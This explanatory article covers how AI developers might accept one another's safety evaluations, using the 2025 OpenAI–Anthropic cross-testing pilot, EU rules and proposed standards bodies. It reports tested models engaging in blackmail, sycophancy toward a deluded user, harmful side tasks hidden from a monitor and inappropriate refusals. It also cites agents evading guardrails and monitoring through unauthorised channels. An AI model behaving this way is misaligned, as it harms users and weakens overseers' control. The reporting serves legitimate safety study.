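# Accepting another AI developer's safety evaluations, attestations and certificates

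## What it means for one developer to accept another's safety results

Mutual acceptance of safety results is a proposed arrangement in which one AI developer relies on another's safety tests instead of repeating them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, already test their own models before and after release for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for unwanted behaviour, such as helping a user plan a crime. Much of this testing still takes place inside the company that built the model, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Another company that reads the results has to decide whether to rely on them.

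Repeating another developer's safety tests is slow. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that a quick automated round takes one to two weeks, including reporting, and that a deep round with domain experts can take several weeks. An outside tester may also lack the necessary access. Unless the developer supplies a version of the model without refusals, the tester may have to get around them to find out what the model can do.

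### One test result and the statements around it

Suppose Developer A sends its model 500 harmful requests and reports that the model complied with 20 of them, or 4%. Developer B wants to build a product on that model and has a limit of 5%. A is the issuing developer, which produces the result, and B is the receiving developer, which must decide whether to rely on it. The reported rate is below B's limit, but whether B can rely on it depends on the evidence B has received, which could be anything from a number on a web page to a certificate from an independent laboratory.

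Conformity assessment is the practice of demonstrating that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Other industries have settled terms for it, and most of the terms B needs are in *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

The 4% is an *evaluation result*, which is what a stated test found about a stated system in a stated configuration. Someone has to set a limit before 20 failures in 500 can be judged acceptable or unacceptable.

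An *attestation* is a statement, signed by an identified party, that a fact holds or that somebody did a test. If A's head of safety signs a statement that A ran these 500 requests on this version of the model and counted 20 failures, B has an attestation and knows whom to blame if it is false. ISO/IEC uses the word more narrowly, for a statement that the object meets specified requirements, and calls such a statement a declaration when the object's provider makes it. The difference matters to B because A can honestly sign for the 4% failure rate without claiming that 4% is good enough for B's product. ISO/IEC also says that an attestation does not amount to a contractual or legal guarantee.

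*Certification* involves a third party, which ISO/IEC defines as independent of the provider and having no interest in using the product. The third party gives written assurance that the model meets a named standard, which might set the same 5% ceiling. If A hires an outside firm that acts on A's behalf and under A's control, ISO/IEC counts the firm's work as A's own, not as third-party work.

OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's part of the work, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. In The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people who spoke to Reuters said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators working inside the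 companies could publish. Anthropic answered that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and does not ask to approve the full text. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a report that the developer can veto is hard to call third-party.

A competitor that tested A's model with no plan to use it would meet the definition of a third party, because A does not control it and it has no interest in the model as a user. It would still have a commercial reason to make A's model look bad. ISO/IEC treats freedom from such conflicts as a separate property, impartiality. If B, which plans to use the model, ran the 500 requests itself, that would be second-party testing.

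In *accreditation*, an authoritative body confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. B can use this to judge how seriously to take the certificate, but accreditation alone gives B no information about A's model.

*Recognition* is B's act of treating A's result, or the certificate, as if it were B's own for a stated purpose. If B launches relying on the 4% and runs no test, it has recognised A's result. B might do this for a chat product but not for one that can read customers' email. ONAC, Colombia's accreditation body, has a glossary of the 2004 edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary with separate entries for the acceptance and the acknowledgement of results. B could likewise acknowledge that A's test was sound and still decline to rely on it.

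### What the 4% measures

Safety tests measure different things, so one kind of result cannot replace another. Capability tests measure what a model can do when the tester pushes it as hard as possible. The AI Security Institute tries better prompts, additional training, extra software and attempts to break the safeguards, but says it is still far from being able to claim that it reaches a model's full capability. A low score may therefore mean that the tester stopped too early. Scores can also be too high if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring.

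Tests of tendency, which researchers also call propensity, measure what a model does when it could do otherwise. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy, self-preservation and support for human misuse among the propensities examined. It lists the ability to undermine safety evaluations and oversight separately, as a capability.

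Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections work. Some protections are trained into the model, such as refusals, and others operate outside it, such as input and output filters and monitoring of how people use the model.

A's 4% is mainly a result about safeguards, since it is the rate at which refusal failed on one list of requests. It doesn't measure how useful the 20 answers would be to a criminal. Answers from a weak model might be useless, while a single answer from a strong model might be dangerous, so B needs a capability result as well as the refusal rate. Business Standard reports that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a request at first and then comply once the user has rephrased it several times.

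B also has to ask what A tested. A system consists of a model (the trained network), its harness and any safeguards placed around it. The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and control loop. The AI Security Institute builds such software to draw out more of a model's ability, for instance by giving it internet access or querying it repeatedly. Bowman and colleagues ran their tests with some of the safeguards outside the model disabled, so their findings apply to a system with fewer safeguards than the product customers use. If A measured 4% with its input filter on, and B will reach the model through a connection without that filter, the 4% doesn't measure the system B will use. B might also add a stricter filter and do better than 4%.

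### Four occasions for reliance

In the example, B is building a product on A's model, so B is a customer and can bargain over terms. Tam's *United States*, a survey of American rules on frontier AI, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A contract could require A to tell B if A repeats the test and gets a different number. The main risk for B is that A's reported failure rate is too low, because B's own users would encounter the extra failures.

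A developer may also use a rival's result to defend its own model. Suppose B argues that releasing its new model adds little danger because A's model is already on the market and is at least as capable. A's model is then the reference model, an already assessed model against which a new one is compared. If A overstated what its model can do, B's model will seem less dangerous by comparison than it is, and B's argument fails. A cautious overestimate that would be harmless to a customer is therefore misleading here. Unequal testing effort causes the same problem. The AI Security Institute uses other leading models as baselines, and it notes that the effort a tester spends on drawing out each model's abilities affects how comparable the scores are. If A spent six weeks on this and B spent two days, B's lower score may reflect the shorter effort.

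Agents raise a different problem. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and one company's agent may have to deal with another's, as when B's purchasing agent negotiates with A's sales agent. B never runs A's model and sees only the messages A's agent sends. A refusal rate is of little use to B here. B wants to know whether A's agent stays within what A authorised, keeps B's data private and does not plant instructions meant to steer B's agent. B also needs some assurance that this is the agent A tested, in the same configuration. These worries have some basis. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) lists reports from September 2026 of agents that got round their guardrails, set up unauthorised channels to communicate with other agents and evaded monitoring.

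Laboratories would also have to accept each other's safety results if they coordinated releases. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models' capabilities. His plan included coordination among frontier laboratories on common safety standards. If laboratories agreed to hold back models above some level of risk, each would be relying on the others' statements about models that it had never used and that might not be public. A laboratory that understated its own model's risk could release while the rest waited. Competition law is another obstacle. Fladgate reports that Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulations.

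Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wants laboratories to test each other's models instead of trusting each other's results. In July 2026 he proposed that rival laboratories review each other's models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He repeated the proposal in September, with three or four of the leading Chinese companies included, and said that his competitors had not accepted it (La Tercera, *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueban los modelos*).

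### The form of a complete claim

The claim "Our model complied with 4% of harmful requests" contains too little information for any of these purposes. A claim that another developer could use has six parts. The right-hand column shows how A might fill them in, using invented details.

| Part | What it fixes | Developer A's claim, filled in |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact version of the model | The version that A released on 1 March |
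| Configuration | The harness, the settings and the safeguards in force | Public interface, A's standard instructions, no tools, input filter off |
| Method | The requests, the number of attempts and the scoring | 500 single messages from a named list, one attempt each; a judge model (a model that scores another model's answers) marked them and people rechecked a sample |
| Date | When the test ran | 3 to 5 March |
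| Result | The count as well as the rate | 20 of 500 complied, or 4% |
| Uncertainty | How far the figure might move on a repeat, and how reliable the scoring is | A range around 4%, and the share of answers on which the judge model and the people disagreed |

The uncertainty line matters a good deal when the result is one percentage point under the limit. The method line matters as much and is easier to overlook, because B's 5% limit also depends on which requests are used and who scores the responses. If B chose its limit with its own list in mind, and A's list contains cruder requests that any model would refuse, then 4% on A's list may correspond to 9% on B's.

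ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about something that has already happened is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. If A's claim includes all six parts, B can verify that A got 4% in March. B still has to validate whether the figure will hold in its own product, with its own tools and customers, and A may know nothing about that product.

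### From Bletchley to late 2026

Governments took up the idea of common testing standards at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The chair's statement of 2 November 2023, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten companies among the participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies joined governments in recognising the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The participants also described safety as a responsibility that developers share with those who deploy the systems, which would cover a company in B's position. But only the governments planned to work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards. Only they planned to share evaluation outcomes with other countries where a model would be deployed, and no company undertook to accept another's results.

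Britain launched its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at the same summit. Looking back on its first year, the institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, but considered them a valuable check on companies' claims.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in a pilot that OpenAI (2025) called the first of its kind. Each company ran its own tests instead of adopting the other's findings. In 2026, attention turned to a common body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It does not appear to have launched by late November 2026.

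The companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These promises concern each company's control of its own models. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, comes closer to an exchange of results. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November 2026. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that others can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. The declaration does not define the format. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on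 AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

American law requires developers to account for their own conduct. According to Tam's summary, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028; the federal proposals have not become law. None of the duties Tam lists covers which safety results one developer may accept from another.

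As of late November 2026, developers test their own models, choose outside assessors to review some of that work, and publish part of the findings in their own formats. No developer appears to have a formal scheme for accepting a rival's safety certificate in place of its own tests, so if B accepts A's 4% as it stands, it does so on its own judgement and at its own risk.

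## The view that developers can accept each other's results directly

The simplest answer to B's problem is for B to read A's complete claim, confirm that nothing is missing and rely on it. On this view, the two companies need no certifier because frontier developers already employ people who can judge each other's tests. No company has adopted the view in full. The closest idea is that rivals should test each other's models, and most of the evidence comes from the one time two rivals did so.

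### Why a rival could be a good judge

People who build frontier models know how such models fail, and their employers have the computing power and software to look for those failures. A rival developer also brings tests that the model's own developer hasn't thought of. Bowman and colleagues argue that designing a scenario to provoke misbehaviour involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all.

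Rivals also have a motive to find faults. Elon Musk, defending his proposal that competitors test each other's models, compared the present system to marking your own homework, La Tercera reports. Competitors would instead do the marking and raise the alarm if they saw cause for concern. He admitted that the scheme might not be perfect but thought it far more likely to find problems. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months" (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*). If a company that would profit from finding a fault in A's model searches hard and finds none, its report deserves more weight than A's own.

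That motive can also produce misleading results. If B plans to use A's model as its reference model, B gains by exaggerating how dangerous A's model is. Companies that test each other regularly, however, have a reason to be lenient. Ehsan warns that two dominant laboratories certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making any model much safer.

B could check a sample of A's results instead of relying entirely on trust. Say A reports that its model complied with 4% of 500 harmful requests when the true figure is 9%. B picks 50 of the requests at random and runs them again. If A's figure were right, B would expect about two failures. With a true rate of 9%, B would still see two or fewer about 15% of the time and miss the misstatement. If A misreported three models in a row by the same margin, the chance that all three passed B's check would be well under 1%, so a company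 that expects to deal with B for years has good reason to report honestly. The calculation assumes that B can test the same system A tested and that both companies count failures in the same way. Both assumptions caused problems when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

### The pilot of June and July 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They showed each other the results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, and both published their reports on 27 August 2025. Each tested through the other's public API, and each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models that would have interfered with the other's tests.

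| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Main method | An AI agent that improvised long conversations | OpenAI's existing tests of instruction-following, jailbreaks, hallucination and scheming |
| Claude's extended reasoning | Off in the automated audits | On in most tests |
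| Scoring | A Claude judge model, with staff reading some conversations | Automated graders, with staff examining examples |

In Anthropic's largest test, the auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. Working from 250 short instructions, it played the user, invented a setting and tried to draw the other model into misbehaviour. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations. It was not told which model had produced them, though in rare cases a model named itself.

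Anthropic found no model from either company to be severely misaligned, but it found concerning behavior in all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than Anthropic expected when the operator's instructions encouraged it, and they usually needed no persuading. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but took more persuading. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3, but o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of these extreme conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy. In the worst cases, a model first urged a deluded user to get help, then began to encourage the delusion a few turns later.

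A second Anthropic auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4, investigated each model 50 times without a starting list of scenarios. It also found OpenAI's models somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. The comparison between o3 and Claude therefore depended on which of Anthropic's two auditors did the testing.

In one test in its report, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's training. On factual questions without access to browsing, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models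 declined less often but made things up more often. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

The pilot gives only moderate support to the claim that rivals find faults. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on, so much of the benefit was confirmation. It found Anthropic's work on unusual subjects more novel, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic said it learned about limitations in its own models and ways to improve its tests.

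### Why the companies declined an exact comparison

Both companies warned readers not to treat the reports as a ranking, citing mainly differences in access and familiarity. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it could not run any test that depends on reading it. It also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

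Anthropic's harness put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic had built it for Claude, and it passed tool commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. A later test used OpenAI's mechanism but still discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. In that test, each model had to complete a harmless task while carrying out a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often, which would make them look more dangerous, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to the way its own software handicapped the others.

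Each company's prompts favoured the other company's models. To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations containing attacks that human testers had found against particular models, and it had designed the set to probe its own. An attack that works on GPT-4o may miss Claude's weak points, so Claude could be expected to score well. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had the reverse bias because its researchers had designed them around Claude's known problems. The researchers also had to change the scenarios before running them on o3 and o4-mini. In the changed version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, and Anthropic advised against comparing these rates directly with those of other models.

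Anthropic's audits ran Claude without extended thinking, the setting in which it reasons at length before answering, while OpenAI left reasoning on in most tests. The effect of reasoning was not consistent. Claude did better with reasoning off in one of OpenAI's jailbreak scenarios, and Opus 4 did worse on scheming with reasoning on. A developer relying on either report would need to check which setting its own product uses.

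The graders also made mistakes. In another jailbreak scenario, Claude appeared to do worse than o3, but the gap closed when OpenAI accounted for the automated grader's errors. Anthropic trusted its judge most on serious misuse. It published no scores for strategic deception and self-preservation because the auditor often failed to set up the scenario properly and the judge often lost track of what had happened.

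OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but neither issued a certificate for the other to accept. Anthropic's tests of GPT-4.1 did not lead OpenAI to stop its own. Anthropic wrote that it expected such joint work to remain a small part of its safety testing. It thought the exchange took too much organising and suggested that publishing the tests themselves would be easier to scale up.

The two companies later discussed a longer-term arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, relays the reported terms: a legally binding agreement, API access to each other's commercial models, and no retention of the data collected. Rai describes the talks as still under way. Ehsan, relying on a podcast's summary of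 the reporting, writes that the companies reached the stage of formal contracts and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's account better. As reported, the agreement would have provided for testing but would not have required either company to accept the other's findings.

### The "similarly safe or safer" clause

European rules come closer to formal acceptance. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies.

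The Code encourages cooperation in general terms. Its signatories recognise the advantages of "sharing model evaluations methods and/or infrastructure", and may agree to share information about risk as long as they protect sensitive information. They also "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to a model's risks. In the operative text, this exemption applies to earlier assessments of the same model. One company's assessment can apply to another company's model only through a clause about models that are "similarly safe or safer".

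To use the clause for a new model, B has to go through the steps separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons.

1. B picks a reference model. The model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full assessment, with an acceptable outcome and a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. B must also have no other good reason to think that the model's risk is unacceptable.
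2. B must know the reference model well, including its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes that a developer has this knowledge of its own models. For anyone else's, B can rely on the same presumption only if it has all the information it would need to assess the model in full, including the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained network.
3. B compares the two. It must foresee no materially different way for its own model to cause the harm, its model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, and it must know of no other difference that would raise the risk.
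4. B leaves a safety margin for measurement error and for whatever it does not know about the reference model.

If B's model passes, the Code exempts B from using independent outside evaluators for that risk, but B still has to do its own assessment of the model.

B runs the benchmarks on its own model and could run them on A's as well, so under the clause it relies on A only for the judgement that A's model was acceptably safe. If that judgement was wrong, two unsafe models are on the market, and no outside evaluator was required to examine B's.

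The clause rarely applies between companies, mainly because the second step requires knowledge of the model. The kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025 does not disclose parameters or architecture. According to ITPro, OpenAI gives its outside assessors model checkpoints, source code and training data, but it has no reason to give these to Anthropic. The clause applies more naturally within one company, for example when a developer releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. The most likely exception is a rival's model with freely downloadable parameters, although B may still know little about how the rival trained it.

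Another exemption in the Code applies across companies much more easily. Developers must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing it. A rival's release can therefore remove B's security duties even if the two companies have no contact.

### When a rival's release changes a company's own safeguards

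Companies have written similar provisions into their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this provision may change.

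Anthropic's earlier policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a comparable footnote. If another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, went further and dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

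These clauses make one developer's decisions depend on facts about another's model, and they tend to weaken safeguards. As with a reference model, the more dangerous mistake is to overestimate the rival's model. If developer A exaggerates its model's hacking skill and developer B relaxes its own protections in response, B adds a new danger. A press release or a self-reported benchmark score should not be enough evidence for that decision.

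### Selective reporting, secrets and dangerous details

A developer can mislead a rival without making up any numbers. Suppose developer A's model actually complies with 6% of harmful requests, and developer B's limit is 5%. If A tests the model on ten separate lists of 500 requests each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one list will come out below 5%. A could report only its best result, which would be accurate but would mislead B into thinking the model meets its limit.

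B can reduce this danger by choosing the requests itself, or by having A state in advance which tests it will run and then report all the results. The companies in the 2025 pilot instead avoided the problem by having the tester, rather than the company under test, choose the tests. This prevents A from choosing tests that flatter it, but B could choose tests that make A look bad.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle to testing than to acceptance. Ehsan argues that a company that lets a rival probe its model reveals the model's abilities, guardrails and weak points. The commercial harm is immediate, while the safety benefit is spread thinly over everyone. A tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is known as distillation. The terms that Rai reports would limit both problems, since each company would query only models already on sale and would keep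 none of the data. A rival would therefore learn little that it could not learn as a paying customer. The protection is much weaker if a company switches off its filters for the tester or shares a model before release, when a warning would be most useful.

Accepting A's claim without testing avoids much of this, because A sends B a description and keeps the model. But the description has to be detailed enough for B to judge, and the details can be dangerous. For example, a list of the requests that got past A's refusals also shows other people how to get past them. Bowman and colleagues redacted the hazardous parts of the conversations they published. A could publish the totals and send the full list to B in confidence, which would satisfy B but leave the public unable to check the claim.

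### Liability

Musk said that if a laboratory released a model after a competitor had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that the warning becomes a written record that the company knew of the danger, so the first company to join a testing scheme acquires such records while companies outside it do not. He concludes that voluntary schemes are unstable and that only a rule binding everyone would remove this disadvantage. Ehsan is an investment columnist and cites no case, but his argument would explain why a company might support cross-testing in public and hesitate after its lawyers reviewed the contract.

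The same consequence is an advantage for people the model might harm, because a company that ignores a specific warning ought to be worse off in court than one that never received it. The problem is that this gives companies an incentive to stay ignorant, but that incentive disappears if refusing to be tested also counts against them.

Acceptance creates a separate liability problem. If B releases a product on the strength of A's 4% and someone is hurt, B may find that it had its own duty to test, and A may face a claim from B over a figure it shared as a courtesy. Customers and suppliers routinely settle who pays by contract, but two rivals who exchange results informally have no such contract. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists the allocation of liability, along with trade secrets and export controls, among the risks that companies must manage if they agree to slow down together.

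### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and safety is not an automatic defence. Much depends on what information the companies exchange. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety work with sharing information about cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Information about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incidents is similar to this threat information. Discussions of release dates, training investment or the pace of development come closer to the decisions on which companies are supposed to compete.

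The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, keeps largely to the safer kind of sharing. In 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. A report of a weakness is useful to other developers, but it does not commit them to accept the reporting developer's judgement that the rest of the model is safe.

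Companies disagree about whether they need new antitrust protection. Amodei has called for a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September 2026 that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited the airline industry as a precedent. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reported that any such proposal had a slim chance of passing in 2026.

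Former and serving antitrust officials mostly side with Lehane. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a concern. Mondaq concludes that existing law can accommodate joint testing, but that the legality of any particular arrangement depends on its facts. A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The question remains open, and contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued both sides of it in November.

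A mutual acceptance scheme could look bad to regulators even if it covered only test results. If the three largest developers accepted only each other's results, a smaller company would have to pay for repeated testing that its competitors avoided. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have already questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. The parties could answer that objection by opening the scheme to any developer that meets published conditions. They would also be wise to let each company decide when to release its models, since agreeing to hold models back could amount to agreeing to restrict output.

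Agency guidance may influence a court but cannot stop a private company or a state from suing, according to Mondaq. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. That suit concerns the pace of development, and an exchange of test results would be easier to defend. The companies would still have to pay for a defense if sued, an expense B could avoid by running the 500 requests itself.

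## The view that acceptance needs a common body and accredited assessors

A and B could avoid many of these difficulties if both trusted the same independent laboratory, because neither would have to judge the other. The laboratory would test A's model, and B would rely on the laboratory's word instead of A's. B would no longer have to wonder whether A picked easy requests or reported only its best list, because the laboratory would choose the requests and report the results.

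A shared laboratory also saves a lot of work. If six developers each test the safety of the other five companies' models, they need 30 rounds of tests. A laboratory that all six trust needs six rounds, so it could spend five times as long on each model for the same total effort.

An assessor can also see more than a rival can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. Few companies would give a competitor this access. A could give it to an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement and let B see only the conclusions. A and B would then exchange little commercial information, which would reduce their antitrust risk.

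### The chain from a standard to acceptance

B can rely on a certificate for A's model only if each of these steps is sound.

1. Experts write a standard. It fixes the requests, the number of attempts, the scoring and the pass mark, and it has to allow for chance. With 20 failures in 500, A's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 2.6% and 6.1%. If the experts want a model with a true rate of 5% to pass no more than one time in 20, they can allow at most 16 failures, so A's model would fail.
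2. An accreditation body examines the laboratory. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. It covers impartiality, staff skills, the soundness of methods and the estimation of uncertainty. It also requires the laboratory to define the rule by which it turns a measurement into a pass or a fail. The accreditation lists the tests it covers, since a laboratory that is good at refusal tests may know nothing about biological weapons.
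3. The laboratory tests the model. A hands over the named version in the named configuration, and the laboratory chooses the 500 requests as the standard directs and reports the count.
4. A certifier decides whether the model passes. ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services. The people who make the decision must not have carried out the evaluation, and the certifier may not design the product or advise on it. The certificate has a scope, which gives the standard, the model version and the configuration.
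5. B accepts the certificate for a stated purpose. B first compares the scope with its own plans, because the certificate doesn't apply if B will use a different configuration. A pass also hides the figure, so a developer whose own limit is 3% needs the laboratory's report as well.

Two separate standards cover how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, including its policies, risk assessments and the people responsible for them. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify such systems. Accredited certifiers already assess AI developers against ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that one of them, the American firm Schellman, had certified it.

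B learns from such a certificate that A has an orderly way of finding and handling risks, but not whether the 4% figure is right, because two companies with equally orderly management can have models that comply with 4% and 40% of harmful requests. For the dangerous abilities of frontier models, the first step in the chain is missing, since no widely accepted standard appears to set a pass mark.

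Products built on models are a little further along. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as security, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests and quarterly retests.

### Hassabis's plan

In a July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would do several of these jobs itself. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

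According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the leading laboratories would fund the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. It would write the assessment protocols, decide which models count as "frontier", and test those models, working with government agencies on national security. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, the body's approval could become a condition for distributing a model in the United States.

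Reports differ on how much time the body would have. Kahn writes that companies would submit models at least 30 days before release, while Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that they would share them up to 30 days before. If Axios is right, a company could share its model the day before launch, too late for even a quick round of automated tests.

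A mandatory version would leave B with little to decide, because every frontier model on the American market would have passed the same tests. It might also affect other countries. Kahn compares the body to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many foreign drug regulators rely on in practice. He adds that a government could still build a dangerous model for its own use outside the scheme.

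The heads of the other two leading laboratories want something similar but disagree about the government's role. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

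Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis.

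The government has since dropped out of the plan. In July, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering such a body under SEC oversight and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. Stan writes that federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies then decided to go ahead on their own.

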